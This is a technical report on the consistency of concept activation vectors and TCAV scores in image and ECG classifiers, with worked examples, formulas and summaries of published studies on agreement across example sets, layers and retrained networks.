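# Consistency of Concept Activation Vectors Across Training Runs and Example Sets

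## How example images become a direction in activation space

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a trained neural network that corresponds to something a person can name, such as stripes, the colour red, or a sign of disease in a retinal photograph. To find one, an analyst collects example images of the concept, records how the network responds to them, and fits a simple classifier that separates those responses from the responses to other images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique, along with testing with CAVs (TCAV), a way to test whether a concept influences the network's predictions. Its main example tested whether stripes influenced an image classifier's recognition of zebras.

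The concept can come from outside the network's training. An analyst can test a zebra classifier for "striped" even if the network never learned that label, and without retraining it. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept with an image search engine, and that was enough to show that arms mattered more to the prediction than the other concepts did. But the vector depends on which pictures the analyst collects. Consistency is the degree to which classifiers for one concept, in one layer of one fixed network, agree when the analyst fits them again or gives them different pictures. They can agree or disagree separately on the direction of the vector and the location of the classifier's boundary.

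### Activations as points

An image classifier processes a picture in layers, each made up of units. For a given picture, each unit outputs one number, called its activation. The activations of all m units in a layer, listed in a fixed order, represent the picture as a point in an m-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

In practice m is large. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, outputs a block of numbers with a width, a height and a number of channels. Kim and colleagues flatten this block into one vector with width × height × channels coordinates, so a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels gives 100,352 coordinates. The calculations below use two coordinates, since the formulas are the same for any number of coordinates.

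Every layer has its own activation space, so a CAV belongs to one layer. The angle between a stripes vector from an early layer and one from a late layer has no meaning because their coordinates refer to different units and often differ in number. In the networks Kim and colleagues examined, linear classifiers identified colours accurately at every layer, while their accuracy on more abstract concepts such as objects rose in the later layers.

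### The example set

The images used to train a concept classifier are its example set, which contains concept examples and reference examples. The concept examples show the concept, here photographs of striped things. The reference examples are either random photographs or photographs chosen because they lack the concept. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Captum, uses 120 striped images and 120 random ones from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

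The reference images help determine what the vector means. A classifier trained to separate striped images from random photographs learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, which may include the fact that the striped images show textures at all. Kim and colleagues also trained stripes against a mixture of dotted and meshed textures, so the classifier could not rely on the presence of texture. *ConEx* (2026) likewise draws its reference examples from image regions that show other concepts. In a skin-cancer task, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that the choice of reference images could substantially affect what a CAV means.

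### From the classifier to the vector

Write a for the activation vector of an image. A linear classifier gives the image the score

w·a + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate, w·a is the sum w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ, and b is a single number, the intercept. A positive score means "striped" and a negative score "not striped". The points whose score is exactly zero make up the decision boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

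The vector w is perpendicular to that surface, because any two points a and a′ on it satisfy w·a = w·a′ = −b, which gives w·(a − a′) = 0. It points towards the side with positive scores, where the concept examples lie. This w is the CAV. Doubling both w and b changes neither the classifier's answers nor the direction of w, so analysts usually divide w by its length, ‖w‖, to get a vector of length 1.

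Suppose a layer has two units, and a first run (one full fit of the classifier) gives w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing w by its length gives the CAV, (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations (4, 2) scores 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 − 10 = 10, so the classifier labels it "striped". An image at (1, 1) scores −3, so it is labeled "not striped". Dividing the scores by 5 turns them into distances from the boundary. The first image is 2 units away on the striped side, and the second is 0.6 units away on the other side. The boundary is 10 / 5 = 2 units from the origin.

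Suppose a second classifier has the same w but an intercept of −25. Its CAV is also (0.6, 0.8). Its boundary is parallel to the first one but 5 units from the origin, and the image at (4, 2) now scores −5. The CAVs alone can't distinguish the two classifiers, even though the classifiers label the image differently for stripes.

Implementations usually discard b. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* equates the CAV with the classifier's trained weights, and its example classifier returns only the coefficients. Captum's source code saves the weights, the class labels and any statistics the classifier returns, such as accuracy, but has no separate field for an intercept. This is reasonable because the TCAV score doesn't use b. But a saved CAV is not enough to recover the boundary, so anyone who plans to check the boundary later should save b and the unscaled w when fitting the classifier.

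For comparing directions the standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, it equals u·v. Suppose a third classifier has w = (7, 24), which has length 25, and b = −50. Its CAV is (0.28, 0.96), and its cosine similarity with the first CAV, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.936, an angle of about 21 degrees.

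| Classifier | w | b | CAV | Boundary's distance from origin | Cosine with first CAV | Image at (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | −10 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | striped |
| Second | (3, 4) | −25 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | not striped |
| Third | (7, 24) | −50 | (0.28, 0.96) | 2 | 0.936 | striped |

Cosine similarity can also compare a CAV with the activations of a single picture. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO". The top three showed pinstripes, and they attributed this to the suits and ties that a CEO may wear. A CAV reflects whatever its concept examples have in common, whether or not the analyst intended it.

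### Common ways to obtain w

Three procedures account for most CAVs. Logistic regression turns the score w·a + b into a probability that the image shows the concept, and chooses w and b so that these probabilities best fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. A linear support vector machine places the boundary to maximize the margin between the concept and reference examples, with a penalty for each point that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. Difference of means sets w to the average activation of the concept examples minus the average activation of the reference examples, which requires no fitting.

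Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) report in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original TCAV software defaults to a linear support vector machine, and that the official code also features logistic regression prominently. The mean-difference CAV is still in use, for example in *ConEx*. Subtracting two averages gives a direction but no intercept, so a user who wants a boundary must set the threshold separately, as *Concept activation vectors* (2025) does. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) describe a variant that averages only the concept examples, so the choice of random images cannot affect the result.

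### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

The vector describes where striped pictures lie in activation space, but it does not show whether the network uses stripes to recognise a zebra. TCAV tests this using derivatives.

Let h(a) be the network's raw score for "zebra" (the logit, before the network converts its scores into probabilities) when the chosen layer has activations a, and let v be the CAV at length 1. Move the activations of a picture x by a small distance ε along v and look at how the zebra score changes. The rate of change is the directional derivative:

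S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a)·v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for this picture. Li points out in *Detecting Concepts* that the sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV, and is positive under 90 degrees and negative over 90 degrees. The intercept is not in the formula.

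The direction of v does matter, sometimes a good deal. Take a zebra picture whose gradient is (2, −1). With the first CAV from the table, S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. With the third, S = 2 × 0.28 − 1 × 0.96 = −0.4. The two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.936, which most people would call close. S still changes sign because the gradient is nearly perpendicular to both CAVs (80 degrees from the first and 100 from the third).

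The TCAV score turns these derivatives into one number for a whole class. With X for the set of zebra images, it is the share of them whose derivative is positive:

TCAV score = |{x in X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

Suppose ten zebra images have the derivatives 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.05, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. Seven are positive, so the score is 7 / 10 = 0.7, which means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 70% of these images. A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the class score for nearly every image, and a score near 0 means that it lowers the class score for nearly every image. A score of 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

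The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's value, so the image with 0.05 contributes as much as the image with 1.3. A slightly different CAV that moved 0.05 to −0.05 would lower the score from 0.7 to 0.6. The score also doesn't show which images were positive, so two CAVs can both give 0.7 with different sets of seven positive images. Equal TCAV scores are therefore weak evidence that the vectors are equal.

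To test whether the TCAV score tracks what a network does, Kim and colleagues built a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions, and then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched this check for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they reported. The test was small and the concepts were easy to isolate, but it supports reading the score as a fact about the network.

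### Another draw of images gives another vector

A classifier always returns some w, even when both halves of its example set are random photographs. To address this, Kim and colleagues repeated the fitting with fresh batches of random images, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its scores differed from 0.5. This guards against meaningless concepts, but it tests only the scores, which can be stable even when the vectors vary between fits.

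High accuracy does not determine a CAV's direction either. An example set of 240 images is very sparse in a space of 100,352 dimensions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts tested, and attributes this to the number of dimensions far exceeding the number of images. When there is space between two groups, a boundary can tilt slightly and still separate them, so many different CAVs can achieve a perfect training score. Nicolson and colleagues give 80–95% as the typical accuracy of concept classifiers in practice, and accuracy in that range also does not determine the angle.

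For this reason *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random vector that depends on which concept and reference images were drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept examples fixed and vary only the reference images, because labelled concept images are scarce (the widely used Broden collection averages about 50 per concept) and random photographs are easy to get. They warn that the TCAV score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. Scores can also be close. In Captum's tutorial, the same striped images paired with two different random sets gave scores of 1.00 and 0.98 in one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, a difference of one zebra picture in 50.

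A cosine similarity of 0.936 between two vectors fitted for "stripes" is not enough to tell whether the difference between them is a problem. The difference may be sampling noise that more images would reduce, or the two example sets may show different things under the same name, such as fabric in one and fences in the other. Its importance also depends on how the vectors are used. An angle of about 21 degrees between them may leave stripes ranked above dots but still reverse the result for a single zebra image.

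## What should agree, and under which changes

When an analyst compares two classifiers fitted for the same concept, the meaning of the result depends on what changed between the fits. The network's weights, the layer, and the meaning of the concept all have to stay the same. Retraining the network changes the activation space itself. The concept's meaning is the easiest of the three to change by accident, because it depends partly on the reference images.

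In a skin-cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues found that classifiers for medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy against random reference images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they switched to images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" then had a positive cosine similarity with only one other concept, its opposite, "irregular vascular structures" (0.11). They suspect that these two vectors were similar because they shared reference images. Switching from random to "absent" references changes the distinction the classifier learns, so disagreement between vectors trained with the two kinds of reference is not evidence of inconsistency. In a consistency test, new reference images should come from the same source as the old ones.

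### Four changes, from the weakest test to the strongest

With those three things fixed, the analyst changes one thing at a time, so that any disagreement has a known cause.

| What changes between runs | What stays the same | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting seed | Every image | The fitting procedure has settled on one answer for these images |
| Reference examples, from the same source | Concept examples | The vector does not depend on the particular reference images |
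| Concept examples, from one pool | The pool | The vector describes the pool and not a few pictures in it |
| The whole example set, collected separately | The written definition of the concept | The vector describes something that both collections contain |

Changing the fitting seed tests very little. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best w and b for a given example set, so two seeds give different answers only if the optimiser stopped early. A mean-difference CAV uses no seed, so it passes automatically. Results from the original TCAV software are more likely to vary with the seed, because it fits its support vector machine by stochastic gradient descent, which visits the examples in random order. If two seeds give different CAVs, the analyst should correct the fitting procedure before testing anything else.

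Changing the reference examples is common practice. Nicolson and colleagues usually fit 30 vectors per concept and layer, using the same concept images each time but a new random set of reference examples. They also found that averaging can hide differences between individual vectors. For "striped", in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, they reshaped each vector into the layer's grid of positions and measured how much of its length fell at each position. Every vector had more of its length at some positions than at others, and the pattern changed with the random set. Only the average over many vectors was even across the grid.

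Agreement here can make the vectors look more accurate than they are, because they all share the same concept images and therefore the same errors from those images. Suppose an analyst computes mean-difference CAVs from 50 concept images and 200 reference images. Let d be the difference that unlimited images would give, with squared length 4, and suppose the average of the 50 concept images has an error of squared length 4. If the reference images are equally spread out, their average has an error of squared length 1, because there are four times as many of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are usually close to perpendicular to each other and to d, so the squared lengths roughly add, and each CAV has a squared length of about 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

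Two CAVs with the same concept images and different references share d and the concept error. Their dot product is about 8, and their cosine similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. If the analyst also draws new concept images, the two CAVs share only d, and their cosine similarity falls to 4/9, or 0.44. Each CAV has a cosine similarity of 4 / (2 × 3) = 0.67 with d, the direction it is supposed to estimate, so the first two CAVs are much more similar to each other than to d.

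Drawing new concept examples from one pool removes this problem if the draws don't overlap much. Two draws of 80 images from a pool of 100 share at least 60 images, and 64 on average. Splitting the pool into two halves with no shared images is stricter, although each classifier then has fewer images to learn from. Even then, agreement between the halves doesn't show that vectors from other pools would match. If every striped picture in the pool shows fabric, both halves will give similar vectors for striped fabric.

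The strongest of the four tests compares vectors from separately collected example sets. Ideally, a different person collects the second set from another source, using only the written definition of the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) in which vectors for the same concept from different example sets could have low cosine similarity. Agreement would support using the concept's name beyond one collection, though two people who use the same search engine may well introduce the same bias. Disagreement should be judged against a baseline, because a new collection also contains a different sample of images. If vectors from two halves of one pool have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, a similarity of 0.6 between two collections is no evidence that they show different things.

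### Direction and boundary location

A difference in boundary location matters for some uses but not others. TCAV scores don't depend on the intercept b. Neither does steering, which means adding a multiple of the concept vector to a network's activations to push its output towards the concept, or subtracting it to push the output away.

Ranking images also needs only the direction. With w = (3, 4), images at (5, 5), (4, 2) and (1, 1) have w·a equal to 35, 20 and 7, and adding any b leaves that order unchanged. Labels also depend on b, as with the image at (4, 2) in the earlier table of classifiers. Counting the striped images in a collection, or flagging each input that shows a concept, therefore requires both the direction and the location to agree.

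The TCAV score can stay unstable even after the direction has settled. Wenkmann and Garreau found that as they added reference images, the variance of the vector kept shrinking, but the variance of the TCAV score often levelled off. They attribute this to borderline images, whose derivative along the settled direction is close to zero. The sign of that derivative can flip however small the remaining error in the vector is. If 30 of 50 zebra pictures are clearly positive, 10 are clearly negative and 10 are borderline, the score can fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, even for nearly identical vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore treat a stable direction and a stable TCAV score as separate goals. Steering and removing bias from a network depend on the direction, while ranking concepts by importance depends on the score.

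### Other meanings of "consistency"

Papers on concept vectors use the word in several ways, so a claim that a vector "is consistent" can't be taken at face value.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, come closest to the definition used here. They define consistency as the average cosine similarity between the vectors from separate runs, which covers direction but not the boundary. They fit each concept 15 times from different starting conditions, using 80 images per concept for training and 20 for validation. They separately measure how well the classifiers distinguish the concept from other concepts, and multiply this by consistency to get what they call stability. The product is convenient for choosing a layer, but it doesn't show which factor is low.

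Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it approaches a fixed limit as the data grow, though "convergence" is a less confusing name for this. Wenkmann and Garreau's central assumption is consistency in this sense. They assume that the fitted weights approach a fixed vector as the number of reference images goes to infinity, with the concept images held fixed, and they check this empirically. If the assumption holds, fits with enough reference images will agree with each other, but the limit will still depend on the choice of concept images. In the worked example above, unlimited reference images would bring the two CAVs that share concept images to a cosine similarity of 1, but each would still have a cosine similarity of only 4 / (2 × √8) = 0.71 with d.

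In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) call a layer robust if a concept vector retrieves about the same share of the relevant images whatever the random seed. The seed selects the non-concept examples, so in this report's terms they vary the references. They sort images by an inner product with the vector and mention no intercept, which suggests that their measure tests the vector's direction, not the boundary's location. A steady retrieval rate is also weaker evidence of consistency than a steady vector, because two vectors could each retrieve 40 out of 100 cat pictures without retrieving the same 40.

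Nicolson and colleagues call vectors in two different layers "consistent" if they have the same effect on the network. This involves comparing two activation spaces, so it needs separate treatment.

### Agreement, accuracy and correctness

Concept vectors can agree closely between runs and still classify poorly. Mikriukov and colleagues tested vectors for stripes, zigzags and dots in several image classifiers. In one version, they averaged the activations over all channels, leaving one number for each position in the layer's grid. In the deepest layer they examined in ResNet-50, these vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 across 15 runs, close to the maximum of 1. Their F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of concept images found, was 0.423 out of 1. If the three concepts were equally common in the test images, a classifier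 that labelled every image "stripes" would have scored 0.5. Mikriukov and colleagues take the weak separation as support for the view that networks encode concepts in combinations of channels, information that averaging over the channels discards.

Vectors can also classify well while pointing in different directions. In the deepest layer examined in another classifier, EfficientNet-B0, the vectors had an F1 score of 0.979 but an average cosine similarity of only 0.638 when all coordinates were kept. A user who only wants labels may be satisfied with any one of these vectors.

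A vector can also be consistent and accurate but have the wrong name. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements, in which each image contains four shapes with known colours and textures. In one version, all the red shapes were triangles and all the triangles were red. In a network trained on it, the "red" vectors were nearly as similar to the "triangle" vectors as to one another. Someone who had only the "red" vectors would see good agreement between runs but couldn't tell that "triangle" described them just as well.

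This can lead to a wrong conclusion about the network. In another version of Elements, only triangles could be red, but triangles also came in other colours. TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't involve colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score to the association between the "red" and "triangle" vectors. Refitting the concept classifier with more images of the same kind would reproduce the error. Comparing the "red" vector with the vectors of other concepts exposes it.

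### Comparing layers

CAVs from two layers have no meaningful cosine similarity, but they could still have the same effect on the network, and Nicolson and colleagues give this idea an exact definition. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations a₂ of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent across the two layers if, for every input,

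f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Adding v₁ to the earlier layer's activations a₁ and running the network forward must give the same later-layer activations as adding v₂ directly to a₂. Since a₂ = f(a₁), this means f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂ for every a₁.

Nicolson and colleagues prove, for differentiable f, that this is possible if and only if f has the form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma

where M is a matrix that sends v₁ to v₂, and g is periodic with period v₁, which means that g(a + v₁) = g(a) for every a. (They write a constant term separately, and here it is part of g.) The reason is short. Take any matrix M with Mv₁ = v₂ and subtract Ma from f(a). A step of v₁ adds v₂ to f(a) and also adds v₂ to Ma, so it leaves the difference unchanged, and that difference is g.

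A purely linear f meets the condition for any v₁ that it doesn't map to zero. Real networks put nonlinear functions between their layers, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single unit, increasing the input by 2 raises the ReLU's output from 1 to 3 if the input starts at 1, and from 0 to 1 if it starts at −1, but leaves the output at 0 if it starts at −5. No single v₂ fits all three cases. A network could in principle learn a function with the required form, but Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that its period would match a CAV.

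The definition is demanding, since it requires exact equality for every input. To see how far real vectors fall short, they measured the consistency error

‖f(a₁ + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂)‖

for "striped" vectors in ResNet-50, scaling each step to about 1% of the average length of the activations in its layer. They compared the ordinary CAV in the later layer with several alternatives. Vectors fitted to random images, and vectors with random coordinates, did worse than the ordinary CAV, so the "striped" vectors in the two layers do have something in common. A vector that they optimised to make the error as small as possible did better, but its error was still above zero. A poor choice of step size doesn't seem to explain the remainder, because varying the size of the step in the later layer did not reduce the error by much. Their own guess is that the vectors in different layers represent different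 components of the same concept.

TCAV scores can therefore point in opposite directions in different layers. In Elements, "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in both. Nicolson and colleagues measure such conflicts with a score that is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline and 0 when they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so most layers usually agreed. But 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower. With eight layers, 0.5 means a split of six to two. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs in several layers and reporting them all.

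He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement instead. Their method builds one "global" concept vector in three stages:

- For each layer, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This turns CAVs of different lengths into codes of one common length.
- They train a second network to pull together the codes of one concept from different layers and to push them away from codes of vectors fitted to random images.
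- A third network combines the aligned codes into a single one. The decoder for each layer turns this code back into a vector in that layer, which then replaces the ordinary CAV in the TCAV calculation.

The scores became much steadier across layers. For the class zebra in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019 for "dotted" and from 0.185 to 0.042 for "striped". These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the third stage trains the network to minimise the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, which is also what the evaluation measures. The drop shows that the training worked, but not that the layers represent the concept in the same way. If Nicolson and colleagues are right that the layers hold different components of the concept, forcing the scores together may conceal a real difference. Some averages also changed considerably. The average for "zigzagged"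 and zebra in GoogLeNet fell from 0.647 to 0.503, a score that indicates practically no effect.

A test with altered images is better evidence for the method, because the training did not directly optimize for that result. When He and colleagues changed the "dotted" example images to move their activations in one layer towards those of "striped" images, the ordinary TCAV score for "dotted" in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the global vector rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. This is a single case, and a vector that draws on many layers should be harder to move by an attack on one of them. The global vector may be a useful summary for someone who needs one number per concept, but it can't replace a consistency test within a layer.

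### Comparing retrained networks

Suppose an engineer trains the same architecture twice from different random starting weights and fits a "striped" CAV in the same layer of each network. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is close to meaningless, even though they have the same number of coordinates, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary.

Two networks can give the same output for every picture and still have different CAVs for the same concept. In a layer with two units, if unit 1 responds to stripes and unit 2 to dots, the "striped" CAV is (1, 0). Swapping the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, but the "striped" CAV becomes (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0. When a network is trained from a new random start, nothing ties a feature to the same unit as before. The same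 applies to whole channels in a convolutional layer, and 512 channels can be reordered in 512! ways. A second network that starts from the weights of the first may keep the order of its units, but the analyst would have to check this before trusting the cosine.

Some quantities don't depend on the order of the units. Swapping units rearranges w and a in the same way and leaves w·a unchanged, so an analyst can give both networks the same pictures and compare how their concept classifiers rank or label them. TCAV scores don't depend on the order either, since the gradient and the CAV rearrange together. An analyst can also match the units of the two networks by how they respond to a shared set of pictures, then compute the cosine similarity of their CAVs.

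In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) compare retrained networks by the direction of the TCAV effect. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 day-long heart recordings. Given one window with fibrillation and one without, from patients it has not seen, it scores the one with fibrillation higher about 98% of the time. They tested three concepts at three depths in the network: irregular timing between beats, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. For each of the nine combinations, they fitted 200 CAVs on different samples of windows and compared the TCAV scores with those of CAVs fitted to random labels. They took all of these windows from periods without fibrillation so that the CAV classifiers could not simply learn to detect fibrillation.

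They then trained four more copies of the network with new starting weights and a new order of training data, and repeated the analysis on each. In the table, + means the concept raised the network's fibrillation score significantly more often than the random baseline, − means significantly less often, and "ns" means no significant difference.

| Concept | Depth | Original network | Four retrained networks | Outcome |
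|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | −, +, +, ns | Reverses |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | ns, +, ns, + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | −, +, +, + | Reverses |
| Ectopic beats | Final | + | ns, +, +, + | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | −, −, −, + | Reverses |
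| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | ns | −, −, −, − | Replicates (as published) |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | − | ns, −, +, + | Reverses |

Jennah and colleagues count three replications, two inconclusive results and four reversals. Their rule for a replication requires a significant result in the original network and in all four copies. One of the three, distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth, doesn't meet this rule because the original result was not significant. Under the rule as written, the count is two replications, three inconclusive results and four reversals.

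The rule for reversals is lenient because it requires only one significant result in the opposite direction. Requiring two would still leave all four reversals, and requiring three would leave two. This small case study covers one architecture, one dataset and five networks, and Jennah and colleagues say it can't be used to estimate how often reversals happen elsewhere. But it shows that they can happen even when 200 refits in the original network give a clear average effect.

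A reversal of this kind reflects a difference between the networks, not an inconsistency in the CAV. The concept classifier may separate irregular from regular timing equally well in two networks that use this information differently, and the TCAV results will then differ. A hospital that runs one fixed network needs the vector to be consistent only within that network. A claim about how networks of this design detect fibrillation in general would require several retrained copies, with the consistency tests passed in each.

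## Why a single concept region predicts agreement

Within one fixed network, two CAVs for "striped" should agree if the concept region, the part of activation space where the concept's examples lie, is one compact cloud of points. The average of any fair sample of striped images will then be near the centre of the cloud, and the sample will have roughly the same spread as the cloud. The same is true of the reference images if they form a cloud of their own. Two fixed clouds have one best flat boundary, with one w and one b. Classifiers fitted to different samples all estimate that same w and b, so they should resemble each other.

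Current work still uses this picture. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), for example, represents each ImageNet class by the average activations of 100 images and measures how far a new image departs from that average. The average summarizes a class well when its activations form one cloud, but when they form two, it falls between them, possibly where the class has no images.

### The target direction and boundary

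The argument becomes exact if both clouds are Gaussian and have the same covariance matrix S. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. A Gaussian cloud with centre m has a density at the point a proportional to

exp(−½ (a − m)ᵀS⁻¹(a − m))

The expression (a − m)ᵀS⁻¹(a − m) is a squared distance from the centre that accounts for the cloud's shape, so a gap of 2 counts for less in a direction where the cloud is wide.

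Let m₁ be the centre of the concept cloud and m₀ the centre of the reference cloud. If the two kinds of image are equally common, the best guess for a point is whichever cloud is denser there. The logarithm of the ratio of the densities is

½ (a − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹(a − m₀) − ½ (a − m₁)ᵀS⁻¹(a − m₁)

When the brackets are multiplied out, aᵀS⁻¹a appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Everything left is either linear in a or constant, so the log ratio has the familiar form w·a + b, with

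w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

b = −½ w·(m₁ + m₀)

This score is zero at the midpoint of the two centres, a = ½(m₁ + m₀), so the boundary passes through that point. Logistic regression estimates this log ratio, so with enough images and a negligible penalty on the weights, it approaches the same w and b.

Two runs can have the same target direction but different target boundaries. If the example set has n₁ concept images and n₀ references, logistic regression adds log(n₁/n₀) to the intercept b. With ten references per concept image, this term is −2.3, which moves the boundary 2.3/‖w‖ towards the concept images' activations and leaves w unchanged.

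The target also depends on the method. The mean-difference CAV is m₁ − m₀, without the factor S⁻¹. It has the same direction as S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) if the clouds are equally wide in every direction, but otherwise the two can differ a lot. For example, if two units each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8 and m₁ − m₀ = (4, 0), the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.78, however many images the analyst collects.

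Real clouds won't have identical covariances, so the terms in aᵀS⁻¹a don't cancel and the best boundary is curved. A linear classifier fitted to a fixed pair of clouds still has one best flat approximation, so the argument for agreement still holds, but the formula for w is no longer correct.

### One cloud and two clouds in two dimensions

In an example layer with two units, the clouds have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the mean-difference CAV is the right one to use. The references are centred at (0, 0), and to keep the arithmetic short, we assume their sample average is too. The boundary then crosses w at its midpoint.

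Suppose all striped images come from one cloud with its centre at (4, 0). Two analysts each collect about 16 images, which puts a typical error of 0.25 on each coordinate of the average. One gets (4.2, 0.3) and the other (3.8, −0.2). Their CAVs have a cosine similarity of

(4.2 × 3.8 − 0.3 × 0.2) / (4.21 × 3.81) = 0.99

or an angle of 7 degrees. The boundaries are 2.11 and 1.90 from the origin. Direction and location both agree well, from very few pictures.

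Now suppose that striped images form two clouds, such as striped fabric at (4, 0) and fences at (0, 4). The analysts' result depends on how they mix the two. The last three rows of the table ignore sampling error.

| Example sets | Average concept activations | Cosine similarity | Boundary distances from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud, two samples | (4.2, 0.3) and (3.8, −0.2) | 0.99 | 2.11 and 1.90 |
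| Fabric only; fences only | (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 80% fabric; 80% fences | (3.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 3.2) | 0.47 | 1.65 and 1.65 |
| Half and half, twice | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 1 | 1.41 and 1.41 |

The analysts who collected only fabric or only fences would see no sign of a problem, because each classifier gets about 98% of new images right when they come from the same source as its own examples. However, each recognises only about 2% of the other analyst's concept images. The two boundaries, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 2, are different lines but equally far from the origin, so comparing only their distances would suggest that they match.

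The half-and-half sets give nearly the same vector despite the two clouds. With 100 randomly drawn images per set, the share of fabric typically varies by about 5 percentage points, but even sets with 55% and 45% fabric give a cosine similarity of 0.98. The classifier also labels about 92% of images correctly, because its boundary, the line a₁ + a₂ = 2, is 1.41 standard deviations from all three centres. A rule that answers "striped" if either a₁ or a₂ is above 2 gets nearly 97% right. With 92% accuracy and a cosine similarity of 0.98, an analyst has little reason to suspect that the vector points at the empty space between two clouds.

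### Where the inference fails

A single concept region doesn't guarantee agreement. In the earlier example with 50 concept images and 200 references, sampling error in thousands of dimensions was enough to lower the cosine similarity to 0.44, even if all the concept images fell in one region.

When there are few examples, the boundaries that separate them perfectly can also differ widely. With one concept image at (4, 0) and one reference at (0, 0), any w with a positive first coordinate separates them for a suitable b, and two such vectors can point in almost opposite directions. Maximising the margin selects one boundary, but that boundary depends on the few examples closest to it, which change from sample to sample.

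Moving the reference cloud can also change the CAV, even when the striped images stay the same. If the concept cloud stays at (4, 0) and the reference cloud moves from (0, 0) to (0, 3), the mean-difference CAV changes from (4, 0) to (4, −3). The two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the boundary's distance from the origin drops from 2 to 0.7.

Agreement doesn't prove that the concept has a single region, as the half-and-half sets show. *α-TCAV* assumes that the concept and reference examples are drawn independently from two distributions, and the variance of its CAVs falls in proportion to 1/N for N examples. The distributions can have any shape, including several separate clusters, but they must stay the same from one draw to the next.

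A single region therefore matters most when the sampling is biased, which in practice means whenever people collect images by hand. If one analyst collects only images with a positive second coordinate from the single cloud at (4, 0), and another collects only images with a negative one, their averages are (4, 0.8) and (4, −0.8), and their CAVs still have a cosine similarity of 0.92. An equally severe bias between fabric and fences reduced the similarity to 0. A compact region limits how much biased sampling can change the CAV's direction, and the limit is tighter when the region is smaller relative to its distance from the references.

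### One region, a flat boundary and one direction

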